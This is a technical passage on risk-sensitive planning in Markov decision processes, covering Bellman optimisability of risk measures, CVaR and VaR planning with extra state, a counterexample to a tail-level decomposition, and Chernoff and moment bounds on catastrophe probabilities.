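The mean square E[C²] fails translation more gradually. With nothing spent, the sure cost gives 25 and the gamble 32. With 4 already spent, the sure cost gives 9² = 81, while the gamble gives (4² + 12²)/2 = 80. Squaring penalises spread, but as the amount spent grows, the spread matters less relative to the gamble's lower mean.

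### From the two properties to the exponential

Marthe and colleagues' main theorem covers criteria that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance W₁, the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. Among these, only the mean and exponential utilities are Bellman optimisable. Applying an increasing function, such as a logarithm, to a criterion does not change how it ranks policies, so the result counts as the same criterion.

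The first step uses independence and the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. For costs between 0 and 8, continuity implies that each cost x has a probability f(x) such that a certain cost of x scores the same as a cost of 8 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise. By independence, replacing each outcome of a random cost C with its equivalent gamble leaves the score unchanged. The result is a single gamble that costs 8 with probability E[f(C)] and 0 otherwise, so ranking policies by s is the same as ranking them by E[f(C)]. This step excludes CVaR, which is continuous but does not rank costs by the expectation of any function.

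The second step uses translation. Adding c to every outcome leaves the ranking unchanged, so the function f(x + c) ranks all random costs exactly as f(x) does. Two such functions can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. For every c there are therefore numbers a(c) > 0 and b(c) with

f(x + c) = a(c) f(x) + b(c) for all x.

The last step solves this equation. Adding n and then m is the same as adding m + n, which gives

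a(m + n) = a(m) a(n) and b(m + n) = a(m) b(n) + b(m).

The continuous positive solutions of the first equation are a(m) = exp(βm) for some constant β. If β = 0, then a is always 1 and b(m + n) = b(m) + b(n). So b is proportional to m, f is a straight line, and the risk measure is the mean.

If β is not zero, swapping m and n in the second equation gives b(n)(a(m) − 1) = b(m)(a(n) − 1). Hence b(m) = κ(a(m) − 1) for some constant κ. Substituting this into the equation for f at x = 0 gives

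f(m) + κ = exp(βm) (f(0) + κ).

So f is an exponential, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The agent is risk-averse when β is positive and risk-seeking when β is negative.

Beiglböck and colleagues use this argument in their own proof of a related theorem. Marthe and colleagues take a different route to the same end. They let φ(h) be the sure cost equivalent to an even gamble on 0 and h. By translation, the gamble on x and x + h must then be equivalent to x + φ(h) for every x:

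½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). The solutions are again straight lines and exponentials, with β = 4φ″(0). This proof requires f to be twice differentiable, which Marthe and colleagues justify by approximation. The proof using a and b requires only continuity.

The theorem does not cover the worst possible cost because that criterion is not continuous. A cost that is 8 with probability 0.001 and otherwise zero is at a W₁ distance of only 0.008 from a cost of zero, yet its worst case is 8. The worst case still has an exact recursion, in which the worst cost from a state is the immediate cost plus the largest worst cost among the possible next states.

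VaR and the catastrophe probability are not continuous either, but even a discontinuous criterion needs both properties to have an exact recursion. The failures shown in the table are therefore enough to rule out these two criteria.

### Law invariance with time consistency

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, had already reached nearly the same conclusion in a setting without actions or policies. They considered a family of risk measures, one for each step, that satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance and give zero risk to a zero cost. They also assumed law invariance, time consistency and relevance, which requires that a cost that is positive with some probability and otherwise zero has positive risk.

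Only entropic risk satisfies all these requirements, where β = 0 gives the mean and β = ∞ gives the worst case. Negative values of β are also possible but make the measure risk-seeking. Among these measures, only the mean and the worst case are coherent. A planner who requires coherence, law invariance and time consistency must therefore either ignore risk or consider only the worst outcome.

VaR fails relevance because at α = 0.3 it assigns zero risk to a cost of 8 that occurs with probability 1/4. CVaR satisfies relevance and fails only time consistency.

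Beiglböck and colleagues showed that two steps are enough for this result, whereas the original proof used an infinite horizon. They start from a cost that follows the distribution μᵢ with probability pᵢ. By law invariance, the planner may assume that the first step reveals which μᵢ applies and the second step draws the cost from it. By time consistency, replacing each μᵢ with a constant cost equal to its risk leaves the overall risk unchanged.

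CVaR at α = 0.5 fails this replacement test. Replacing the gamble in the running example with its risk of 8 gives a cost of 0 or 8 with equal probability, which has a CVaR of 8, but the CVaR of the original cost is 4. Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti showed in the 1930s that the averages that pass such a test are those of the form u⁻¹(E[u(C)]) for an increasing function u. Translation invariance then leaves only linear and exponential u.

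The theorem assumes that every step has new, continuously distributed randomness, so that the first step can produce any mixture. In a single small problem, another measure may also be consistent. For example, CVaR at α = 0.5 leads to no error in the version of the running example where ending at once costs 6, because the sure cost has the lower CVaR both in the choice state and from the start. This consistency may not hold when the model changes.

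Kupper and Schachermayer also dropped translation invariance, replacing it with strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions. Every measure of the form u⁻¹(E[u(C)]) then qualifies, including the root mean square, √E[C²], for positive costs. An agent that minimises the root mean square never has reason to change its plan, provided that it keeps counting what it has already spent. But its best action depends on that amount, as the example with 4 already spent showed. Time consistency alone therefore does not give a recursion over the original states. The recursion also needs translation invariance, which makes past costs irrelevant.

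The same pattern holds in continuous time. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) studies risks driven by Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. A risk measure that is translation invariant, law invariant and time consistent must again be entropic. Without translation invariance, a large class of other measures remains, each a certainty equivalent whose utility function may change with time.

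### Statistics that can be evaluated together

The theorem on Bellman optimisable criteria is about finding a best policy. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier, because a recursion can track several numbers at once and there are no actions to choose between.

In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values in one state can be computed from the immediate cost and the values of the same statistics in the next states. Sobel showed in 1982 that the mean and variance form such a set.

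For the gamble in the running example, the choice state has mean 4 and variance 16, and ending at once has mean 0 and variance 0. The average of the two variances is 8. The means each differ from their average by 2, which adds 4, so the variance from the start is 12. The recursion therefore needs the means as well as the variances.

Rowland and colleagues showed which finite sets of expectations E[f(C)] can be closed. After a cost g, the recursion needs E[f(g + X)], where X is the cost still to come. It can compute this only if f(g + x) is a weighted sum of the functions already in the set. Few finite sets have this property for every g. Without discounting, they are, up to weighted sums, the sets

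xˡ exp(λx) for l = 0, 1, …, L.

When λ = 0, the set consists of the first L moments, and when L = 0, it contains one exponential. Marthe and colleagues proved the converse for the undiscounted case, that every set of this form is closed.

A recursion can evaluate some statistics that it cannot optimise. The second moment forms a closed set with the mean, since E[(g + X)²] = g² + 2g E[X] + E[X²]. But this formula weights the mean by 2g, so the best trade-off between the mean and the second moment changes with the cost g already incurred. Only the mean and the exponentials form closed sets on their own, and they are also the only continuous criteria that a recursion can optimise.

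*Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) extends the analysis to statistics that are not expectations. The maximum and minimum can be Bellman closed, but no finite set of statistics that includes a quantile can be.

A recursion can still approximate the cost distribution. Marthe and colleagues analysed one that stores N equally weighted points for each state, placed at the distribution's quantiles, and rounds back to N points after every step. Over H steps, the W₁ error is at most H²Δ/(2N), where Δ is the range of the cost in one step. The error in CVaR at level α is at most 1/α times the W₁ error.

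Marthe and colleagues tested the bound on a chain of 70 steps, each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, with N = 1,000. The bound is 2.45 for the distribution and 24.5 for CVaR at α = 0.1, although the total averages only 35. The measured CVaR errors grew with the square of the horizon, as the bound does, but matched it only after the bound was rescaled by a factor of 5. A planner who wants a guarantee from the bound needs far more points. With N = 100,000, the CVaR bound would fall to 0.245.

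This approximation evaluates a given policy. If the same kind of algorithm chooses actions by their CVaR, the reversal returns, however many points the algorithm stores. Marthe and colleagues note that such algorithms sometimes find policies with a better mean in practice but cannot guarantee the best CVaR.

### What the other assumptions exclude

With discounting, a cost X in the next state becomes g + γX now, so the ranking must stay the same when costs are multiplied by γ, as well as when a fixed cost is added. Exponential utility with a fixed β does not preserve the ranking under multiplication by γ, so the discounted recursion uses the parameter βγᵗ, which shrinks with t.

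The theorems also assume that the recursion runs over the original states. Adding the cost accumulated so far to the state makes many more criteria solvable, but it also makes the problem larger. For example, *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) uses this method to minimize weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

Law invariance is the other assumption a planner can give up. Beiglböck and colleagues propose a weaker version, adapted law invariance, which lets the risk depend on when the cost becomes known as well as on its distribution. Under their regularity conditions, a time-consistent measure satisfies it exactly when it can be computed backward from the last step to the first, applying a law-invariant measure to the next step's value each time. One-step CVaR applied at every step is an example.

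### Uncertain transition probabilities

So far the planner has known the transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats them as random. Each possible set of probabilities gives a policy an expected discounted total. The planner applies a risk measure to that expected total, so the measure accounts for uncertainty about the model but not for randomness within a single run.

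Benyamine and colleagues found that even fewer measures have a recursion here. They considered law-invariant measures that are monotone and not constant, and they distinguished two kinds of uncertainty:

| How the probabilities behave | Measures with a recursion over states |
|---|---|
| Drawn once and then fixed | worst case, best case |
| Drawn afresh at every step | worst case, best case, mean |

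Entropic risk is absent from both rows because it does not scale in proportion when a cost is multiplied by a constant. This model requires such scaling because an unknown probability multiplies the value of the next state. The risk of a sum of independent quantities must also equal the sum of their risks, which excludes CVaR. By an existing theorem, monotone measures with this additive property are weighted averages of entropic risks with different parameters. Proportional scaling leaves only weights on the best case, the mean and the worst case, and a further argument about products shows that all the weight must be on one of the three.

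The mean drops out in the first row because a run carries information about the model. In an example from the paper, the agent incurs a cost of 1 per step while it is in a certain state, and it stays there with an unknown probability that is uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the true value averaged over this probability is 2 log 2, about 1.386. If the recursion held, it would return this value unchanged, but it returns 1.347. Staying once is evidence that the probability of staying is high, and the value of the state alone cannot reflect this.

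The result depends on applying the risk measure only to the model. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) instead applies entropic risk both to the uncertain model and to the random outcomes of a run, and it draws a new model at every step. By the tower property, the two layers combine into one entropic risk. The problem then reduces to an ordinary entropic MDP with the average transition probabilities, and the recursion with parameter βγᵗ solves it exactly.

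For measures such as VaR and CVaR of the model uncertainty, Benyamine and colleagues suggest the same alternatives as in a known model. The planner can either keep the measure and add information to the state, or keep the original states and use a nested measure that is not law-invariant and is harder to interpret.

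## CVaR and quantiles of the total cost: solving with extra memory

Minimising CVaR requires adding information to the state, because only entropic risk, the mean and the worst case have an exact recursion over the original states. One method adds the cost so far and gives the right answer. Another adds a tail level that changes from step to step. Researchers used this second method for eight years before Hau and colleagues showed that it can get the best policy wrong.

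### Planning with a remaining threshold

The sound method starts from the minimisation formula for CVaR given earlier, here with z as the threshold:

CVaR = min over z of { z + (1/α) E[max(C − z, 0)] }.

Raising z slightly raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the expected excess at the rate P(C > z). The two effects cancel when P(C > z) = α, so the best z is the VaR. Adding the VaR to the average excess over it in the worst fraction α of runs gives the average cost in those runs.

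*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) turned this formula into a planning method. The planner minimises over both policies and z, and the order does not matter. So the planner can first find, for each z, the policy with the lowest expected excess E[max(C − z, 0)], and then pick the best z.

The expected excess has a recursion once the state includes the remaining threshold r, which is z minus the cost so far. Let Wₜ(s, r) be the lowest expected excess from state s at step t with r remaining. After the last step, W(s, r) = max(−r, 0), the amount by which the run overshot. Before that,

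Wₜ(s, r) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Wₜ₊₁(s′, r − g(s, a)).

This is the ordinary recursion for expected cost in a larger MDP, whose states are pairs (s, r) and whose only cost comes at the end. Bäuerle and Ott proved that a policy using the rest of the history cannot do better.

Discounting needs only a small change. The new remaining threshold is (r − g)/γ, and the right-hand side gains a factor γ, because max(g + γX − r, 0) = γ max(X − (r − g)/γ, 0). Bäuerle and Glauner point out that CVaR needs only one extra variable, while general convex functions of the total cost need a second to track the discount.

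In the running example, the agent has spent nothing when it chooses between the sure cost and the gamble, so r = z. At α = 0.5, the probability 1/2 of reaching this choice cancels the factor 1/α = 2, so for z ≥ 0 the quantity to minimise is z plus the smaller of the two excesses.

| z | Excess, sure cost | Excess, gamble | Better option | z + W/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | gamble | 4 |
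| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | gamble | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | either | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | sure cost | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | sure cost | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | sure cost | 6 |

The minimum is 4, at z = 0, where the agent gambles. If the agent takes the sure cost, the lowest value is 5. These are the two CVaRs computed earlier.

The last column is flat between z = 2 and z = 5, so a search that starts at 4 and takes small steps would find no improvement and miss the optimum. For a single policy the quantity is convex in z, but the minimum over several policies need not be, so the planner should check every candidate z. If costs are whole numbers, it only needs to check whole-number values of z, because the VaR is one of the possible totals.

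The method also handles the version in which ending at once costs 6. The term max(6 − z, 0) is added to the quantity to minimise, which then has a minimum of 6, reached for z between 5 and 6. At those thresholds the agent correctly takes the sure cost. The threshold set at the start thus contains what the agent needs to know about the runs that never reach the choice state.

The recursion for W does not contain α, so one table works for every tail level, and only the starting threshold changes. At α = 0.1 in the original example, the agent minimises z plus five times the smaller excess. The minimum is 5, at z = 5, so the agent takes the sure cost.

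In a numerical example of a repeated casino game, Bäuerle and Ott found that more cautious tail levels narrowed the distribution of the final capital and lowered the probability of ruin. The method can also be used for learning when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) uses the remaining budget as the extra state, adds exploration bonuses, and bounds how much the learner loses while learning.

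### What the optimal agent does after bad luck

Now suppose that every run reaches the choice state, but the agent has already accumulated a cost of 0 or 6 with equal probability. The tail level is again 0.5.

| Policy | Distribution of C | CVaR at α = 0.5 | P(C ≥ 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the sure cost | 5 or 11, each with probability 1/2 | 11 | 0 |
| Always the gamble | 0, 6, 8 or 14, each with probability 1/4 | 11 | 0.25 |
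| Sure cost after 0, gamble after 6 | 5 with probability 1/2, 6 or 14 with probability 1/4 each | 10 | 0.25 |

The best policy's choice in a given state depends on the cost so far, and no policy that depends only on the state gets below 11. At the best threshold, z = 6, an agent that has incurred no cost can take on a cost of 5 without any excess. Once an agent has incurred a cost of 6, every further unit counts as excess, so it chooses the option with the lower mean.

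This happens whenever costs are non-negative and the remaining threshold has reached zero. Bäuerle and Ott show that W is then the lowest expected remaining cost minus r, so the agent ignores risk for the rest of the run. Baier and colleagues describe agents that optimise CVaR or quantiles as behaving recklessly after a series of unfortunate events.

If a total cost of 12 or more is a catastrophe, the policy with the lowest CVaR has one in a quarter of runs, although always taking the sure cost would avoid it. The CVaR of 10 guarantees only that P(C ≥ 12) is at most 0.5. A smaller α fixes the problem in this case, because at α = 0.1 the CVaR is 11 for always taking the sure cost and 14 for the other two policies.

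The agent must also keep to its plan, because recomputing the CVaR in the choice state would bring back the reversal described earlier. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) calls such policies "pre-committed", meaning that the agent may not deviate from them once it has started. In Bäuerle and Ott's interpretation of this commitment, the agent treats the threshold z as its attitude to risk and subtracts each cost from z as it arises, so the rest of the plan stays optimal at every step.

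### Quantiles and the catastrophe probability

The same table gives the best VaR if the final value is set to 1 when r is negative and 0 otherwise. W(s, z) is then the lowest achievable P(C > z) from state s. The best VaR at level α is the smallest z for which this probability is at most α.

Setting the threshold to c, with a final value of 1 when r is zero or negative, gives the lowest achievable P(C ≥ c). Minimising the catastrophe probability itself therefore takes about as much computation as filling in the table for CVaR. In the example with 0 or 6 already spent, the lowest achievable P(C ≥ 12) is zero, reached by choosing the sure cost after 6 has been spent.

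For a given budget, the table needs only one row for all the amounts above it, as Haase and Kiefer note. When a run has no fixed length, the planner also needs to know the largest budget to check when searching for a quantile. Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a budget that suffices under every policy, but with 10 states, a smallest transition probability of 1/2 and α = 0.1, that budget is about 23,600 times the largest single cost.

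### How large the table becomes

The number of pairs depends on how many different totals can occur. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and a coin toss at step k decides whether the agent incurs a cost of 2ᵏ or nothing. A model with about 40 states describes this process, but every sequence of tosses gives a different total, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible totals. Each further step doubles this number. The agent needs only 21 bits to store its total, but the planner must work out the best action for every possible total.

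The planner can keep the table small by rounding every cost up to a multiple of δ. This raises the total over H steps by at most Hδ, so the CVaR of every policy also rises by at most Hδ. With 20 steps, costs of at most 10 per step and δ = 0.1, the table has about 2,000 rows per state and the error is at most 2. The computed value is never below the true CVaR, so if it is below c, then P(C ≥ c) ≤ α still holds.

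Baier and colleagues report that optimal policies for quantiles and CVaR can need exponential memory, and that the best CVaR can be computed in exponential time when costs are non-negative. The budget question is PSPACE-hard. When costs can be positive or negative, the threshold question for CVaR is at least as hard as the Positivity problem in number theory, whose decidability was still open when they wrote.

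### A tail level as the extra state

The cost so far can take any value, which makes it awkward to store on a grid. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proposes storing a number between 0 and 1 instead. The method uses a second formula for CVaR, which writes it as a worst-case average. An imagined adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor between 0 and 1/α, keeping the sum of probabilities at 1, to make the expected cost as high as possible. The adversary does best by putting the full factor 1/α on the worst fraction α of runs, and the expected cost is then the CVaR.

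For a fixed policy, the adversary can also act one step at a time. At tail level y, it multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, and the tail level in s′ becomes yξ(s′). Pflug and Pichler had proved that this decomposition gives the correct CVaR. Chow and colleagues added a minimum over actions:

V(s, y) = min over a of { g(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

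With discounting, a factor γ multiplies the maximum. Chow and colleagues proved that applying this recursion repeatedly converges to a unique solution, and they claimed that this solution is the lowest achievable CVaR for every state and tail level at once. Since y is continuous, their algorithm computes V at a grid of levels and interpolates between them. They tested it by planning a path across a map with thousands of states.

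### The counterexample

Hau and colleagues refuted the optimality claim in 2023 with a problem that has only one decision. They state it in rewards, and subtracting each reward from 100 gives non-negative costs. A run starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B the cost is 90. In A the agent chooses between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The tail level is 0.5.

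With the sure cost, the worst half of runs are those that start in A, and the CVaR is 100. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so the CVaR is (0.2 · 150 + 0.3 · 90)/0.5 = 114. The lowest achievable CVaR is therefore 100.

In the recursion, the adversary gives state A a tail level y and state B the level 1 − y. Each state has probability 1/2, which equals α, so these levels are also the states' weights in the average. B contributes 90(1 − y). In A, the sure cost contributes 100y, while the gamble contributes 150y up to y = 0.4 and 60 for larger y, because the tail then includes all of its bad outcomes.

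| Tail level y in A | Sure cost | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Maximum over all y | 100 | 114 | 96 |

For each fixed policy, the maximum over y is the correct CVaR. The recursion instead takes the lower cost at each y and then the maximum, which gives 96, lower than the CVaR of any policy. This can happen because a maximum of minima is at most the minimum of the maxima and can be strictly lower. In the true problem, the agent commits to an action before the adversary picks y, but in the recursion the agent picks its action after seeing y.

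A finer grid cannot help, because the calculation above used no grid. The recursion may also return a bad policy. Both actions have the value 100 in A at y = 0.6, so the recursion permits either. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble has a CVaR of 114.

The error can also break the guarantee on the catastrophe probability. If a run starts in A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, and α is still 0.5, the recursion again permits the sure cost, which leads to a total of 100 in 60% of runs. But the recursion gives 97.2, which would wrongly imply that P(C ≥ 98) is at most 0.5.

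Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the error always goes in this direction. In terms of costs, the recursion's value for a policy on pairs of state and tail level is never above the policy's true CVaR. They also explain where the gap comes from. In the example, the adversary would put all the weight on A, where the sure cost is 100, but that would raise the level in A to 1. At level 1 the recursion has the agent gamble, with a mean cost of only 60, so the adversary chooses 0.6 instead. In an actual run, the agent always arrives in A at level 0.6 and never switches to the gamble that holds the adversary back.

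Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the method, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Their objection does not affect methods that record the accumulated cost, because those methods swap the order of two minimisations, rather than of a maximum and a minimum. They also refuted a similar decomposition for the entropic value-at-risk.

### Where the tail level does work

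The decomposition still correctly evaluates a policy whose actions do not depend on the tail level, as the columns for the sure cost and the gamble show. A planner can therefore use it to check the CVaR of such a policy obtained by another method.

For VaR, a tail level also works when choosing a policy. The total exceeds z with probability at most α exactly when the planner can divide α among the next states so that each state exceeds z with at most its own share. Hau and colleagues use this to show that

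VaR of C at level α = min over shares y of max over i of VaR of C at level yᵢ, given next state i,

where the shares satisfy Σ pᵢyᵢ ≤ α and pᵢ is the probability of state i. In the running example at α = 0.3, this gives the choice state the level of 0.6 found earlier, at which the gamble's VaR is 0.

The outer operation is now a minimum, like the planner's choice of action, so swapping them introduces no error. No adversary is involved, because the planner itself distributes the allowance for bad outcomes. Hau and colleagues extend the result to longer horizons.

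An earlier recursion for quantiles by Li and colleagues has nearly the same form, but it is wrong in some cases where the distribution has jumps. If a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 is a median, so the planning problem must specify which one to use. Hau and colleagues show that this choice determines whether the shares may use all of α or must stay strictly below it.

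### One policy for every tail level

Chow and colleagues' method also promised a policy on pairs of state and tail level that would be optimal for every starting level. Godbout and Durand proved that such a policy need not exist. Their example is a version of Hau and colleagues' problem with a third action in the state where the agent chooses:

| Starting tail level | Best action | Tail level on reaching the choice |
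|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | second | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | third | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | first | 0.5 |

The agent arrives in the same state at the same tail level in all three cases, but it needs a different action in each. A policy that remembers only the state and the tail level therefore can't choose correctly in all three, whatever algorithm computes it. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each tail level of interest, which they say methods based on accumulated cost also require.

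That restriction applies only if the planner builds the table for one value of z. A table over all remaining thresholds contains a best action for each pair (s, r), whatever α was at the start. If two tail levels strictly require different actions in the same state, their remaining thresholds there must differ, so the conflict in Godbout and Durand's example cannot arise.

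## Chernoff bounds on the probability of a catastrophic total cost

Computing P(C ≥ c) exactly requires a table with a row for every cost the agent may already have accumulated. An upper bound takes much less computation, because the recursion for exponential utility gives the ERM of the total cost using only the original states, and the Chernoff bound converts this ERM into an upper bound on P(C ≥ c). *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* (Chapman and Smith, 2021) proves that the recursion also finds a policy that minimizes the ERM without extra memory, even when states and actions are continuous.

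### Deriving the bound

If a random quantity Y is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(Y ≥ y) ≤ E[Y]/y for every y > 0. Take Y = exp(βC) with β > 0. The exponential is increasing, so C reaches c exactly when exp(βC) reaches exp(βc), and therefore

P(C ≥ c) ≤ exp(−βc) E[exp(βC)].

By the definition of ERM, the expectation equals exp(β · ERM(C; β)), which gives

P(C ≥ c) ≤ exp(−β(c − ERM(C; β))).

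This is the Chernoff bound, whose one-line proof *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces back to Bernstein. The proof treats the total cost as a single random variable, so the bound covers the whole run regardless of how the steps depend on one another or the signs of the costs. Overestimating the ERM weakens the bound but keeps it valid.

The logarithm of the bound is −β times the gap between the threshold c and the ERM. To certify a probability of at most one in a million, the gap must be at least log(10⁶)/β, or about 13.8/β. A larger β makes the required gap smaller but also raises the ERM, so the planner has to search for the best β. For a fixed policy this is easy, because the logarithm of the bound is convex in β. At β = 0 the logarithm is 0 and its slope is E[C] − c, so the best bound is below 1 if the mean is below the threshold and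 the ERM is finite for some positive β.

The right-hand side is the expected value of exp(β(C − c)). This overcounts runs with a total cost below c, which should count as 0, and runs with a total cost above c, which should count as 1. Raising β shrinks the first error and increases the second. Unless a catastrophe is certain, both errors vanish only if the total cost never exceeds c, and then only as β goes to infinity.

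For the gamble in the running example, the bound at c = 8 is ¾ exp(−8β) + ¼, which falls toward the true probability of 0.25 as β grows. At c = 5 the true probability is still 0.25, but the best bound is 0.73, at β = 0.20, because the cost of 8 exceeds the threshold.

### Choosing a policy by its bound

A planner can minimise the bound over both policies and β, in either order. For each β, the recursion finds the policy with the lowest ERM, and the planner then picks the β with the lowest bound. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* uses this method instead of minimising the catastrophe probability directly. The chosen policy depends only on the state and the step, and the planner also gets a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on that policy's catastrophe probability.

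The policy with the lowest bound is not always the safest. In the running example at c = 5, the sure cost has a bound of 0.5, which is also its true probability, and the gamble has a bound of 0.73. The planner therefore chooses the sure cost, although the gamble is half as likely to reach 5.

Minimising the bound also produces a policy that ignores past spending, which can make failure more likely. At c = 8, the safest choice depends on whether the agent has already spent 0 or 3. If the two are equally likely and every run reaches the choice, an agent that remembers its spending fails in a quarter of runs, while always taking the sure cost or always gambling fails in half. The sure cost has the lowest Chernoff bound, 0.5, which equals its failure probability but is twice that of the agent with memory.

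With several policies, the lowest bound at each β is the minimum of several convex functions, so it can have more than one local minimum. A local search over β may then miss the global minimum.

### Three tests of tightness

The first test is a run of 100 steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The bound is on the probability that the total cost reaches 5. The expected exponential cost is (0.99 + 0.01 exp(β))¹⁰⁰, and the bound is tightest at β = 1.65, where the ERM is 2.50. This gives a bound of exp(−1.65 × (5 − 2.50)), or about 0.016. The true probability is 0.0034.

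In the second test, each step either adds 1 to the total cost and continues the run, with probability 0.9, or ends the run at no further cost. (In the similar example in the discussion of infinite values, the first cost of 1 was certain.) The probability that the total cost reaches the threshold c = 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.000027. The best β is 0.0954, just under the value of 0.1054 at which the ERM becomes infinite, and it gives a bound of 0.00073, which is 27 times the true probability. For large c, this ratio grows in proportion to c. It reaches 272 at c = 1,000, but the true probability there is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the bound is still tiny.

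In the third test, a single cost of 1,000 occurs with probability one in a million, and the threshold is 100. The Chernoff bound is 0.35. At the best β, 0.0116, an ordinary run with no cost contributes exp(−1.16), or 0.31, to the bound. The rare run contributes 0.035, far more than its probability of 0.000001, because its cost exceeds the threshold by 900. A larger β would make this second term grow very quickly. Markov's inequality applied to the mean cost of 0.001 gives 0.001/100, or 0.00001, which is 35,000 times smaller than the Chernoff bound.

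### Moment bounds

For non-negative costs, applying Markov's inequality to Cᵏ gives P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[Cᵏ]/cᵏ for every whole number k, where k = 1 is the bound from the mean. The smallest of these bounds is never worse than the Chernoff bound.

To prove this, let m be the infimum of E[Cᵏ]/cᵏ over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on, so that E[Cᵏ] ≥ m cᵏ for every k. Expanding the exponential as a power series gives

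E[exp(βC)] = Σ βᵏ E[Cᵏ]/k! ≥ m Σ (βc)ᵏ/k! = m exp(βc).

Dividing by exp(βc) shows that m is at most the Chernoff bound for every β. The argument requires C ≥ 0 because the terms with odd k could otherwise be negative. It also requires including k = 0, which contributes the trivial bound of 1.

*moment v chernoff* (2018) works through this proof as a textbook exercise. *Operational Interpretations of the Chernoff Inequality* (2019) extends the result from the exponential to every strictly absolutely monotonic function, meaning a function that is positive and whose derivatives are all positive. Replacing the exponential with another such function therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the moments do.

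For a fixed policy, a recursion computes the moments. Let Mₖ(s) be the expected k-th power of the cost still to come from state s. Expanding (g + X)ᵏ, where X is the cost after the current step, gives

Mₖ(s) = Σⱼ (k choose j) g(s)ᵏ⁻ʲ Σ P(s′ | s) Mⱼ(s′),

with j running from 0 to k. The planner carries the first K moments of every state backwards together. In the first test the bound is 0.2 for k = 1, 0.080 for k = 2 and 0.024 for k = 4. It bottoms out at 0.0099 for k = 8 and then rises again.

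A recursion over the original states can evaluate the higher moments of the total cost for a given policy, but it cannot find the policy that minimises them, as the example with E[C²] showed. Moments are therefore best used to tighten the bound on the probability of a catastrophic total cost for a policy that the planner has already found with the entropic recursion.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) offers another improvement for non-negative variables, which subtracts 1 from the exponential before applying Markov's inequality:

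P(C ≥ c) ≤ (E[exp(tC)] − 1) / (exp(tc) − 1) for every t ≠ 0.

For positive t the inequality uses exp(tC) − 1, and for negative t it uses 1 − exp(tC). Both are non-negative and increase with C. The smallest bound over all t is at most the Chernoff bound. As t approaches 0, the inequality becomes Markov's inequality on the mean, and as t goes to −∞, its bound becomes P(C > 0).

| Test | True probability | Chernoff | Best moment bound | Shifted exponential |
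|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, c = 5 | 0.0034 | 0.016 | 0.0099 (k = 8) | 0.016 |
| Repeated cost, c = 100 | 0.000027 | 0.00073 | 0.00020 (k = 10) | 0.00065 |
| One rare cost of 1,000, c = 100 | 0.000001 | 0.35 | 0.00001 (k = 1) | 0.000001 |

The shifted bound is exact in the last row because any cost there is a catastrophe, so P(C > 0) is the probability the planner wants. Unlike the moment bound, the shifted bound can also guide the choice of policy. The best policy minimises E[exp(tC)] for positive t, as before, and maximises it for negative t. The same multiplicative recursion handles negative t with a maximum in place of the minimum.

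However, the result in the last row is no longer exact if every run also has a sure cost of 10. The true probability stays at one in a million, but the shifted bound rises to 0.07, the best moment bound to 0.002 and the Chernoff bound to 0.39.

### Capping the costs

For non-negative costs, a more reliable fix is to cap each step's cost g at c. Capping doesn't change whether the total C reaches c. If no single cost exceeds c, the total stays the same, and if one does, the total is at least c both before and after capping. But capping removes most of the overshoot that spoiled the bound.

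In the third test, the rare cost is 100, and the bound becomes exp(−100β) + 0.000001 (to within a factor of 1.000001). At β = 0.2, it is within 1% of one in a million. With the extra sure cost of 10, the capped bound is 0.0000055, compared with 0.39 without the cap.

The recursion over the original states works as before, with capped costs as its input. Capping can also change the policy. In the running example at c = 5, the gamble becomes a cost of 0 or 5, the bound on its probability of reaching c falls from 0.73 to the true value of 0.25, and the planner now chooses it over the sure cost. However, the planner no longer distinguishes a cost of 100 from one of 1,000, so capping suits only someone who cares about nothing but the probability of reaching c.

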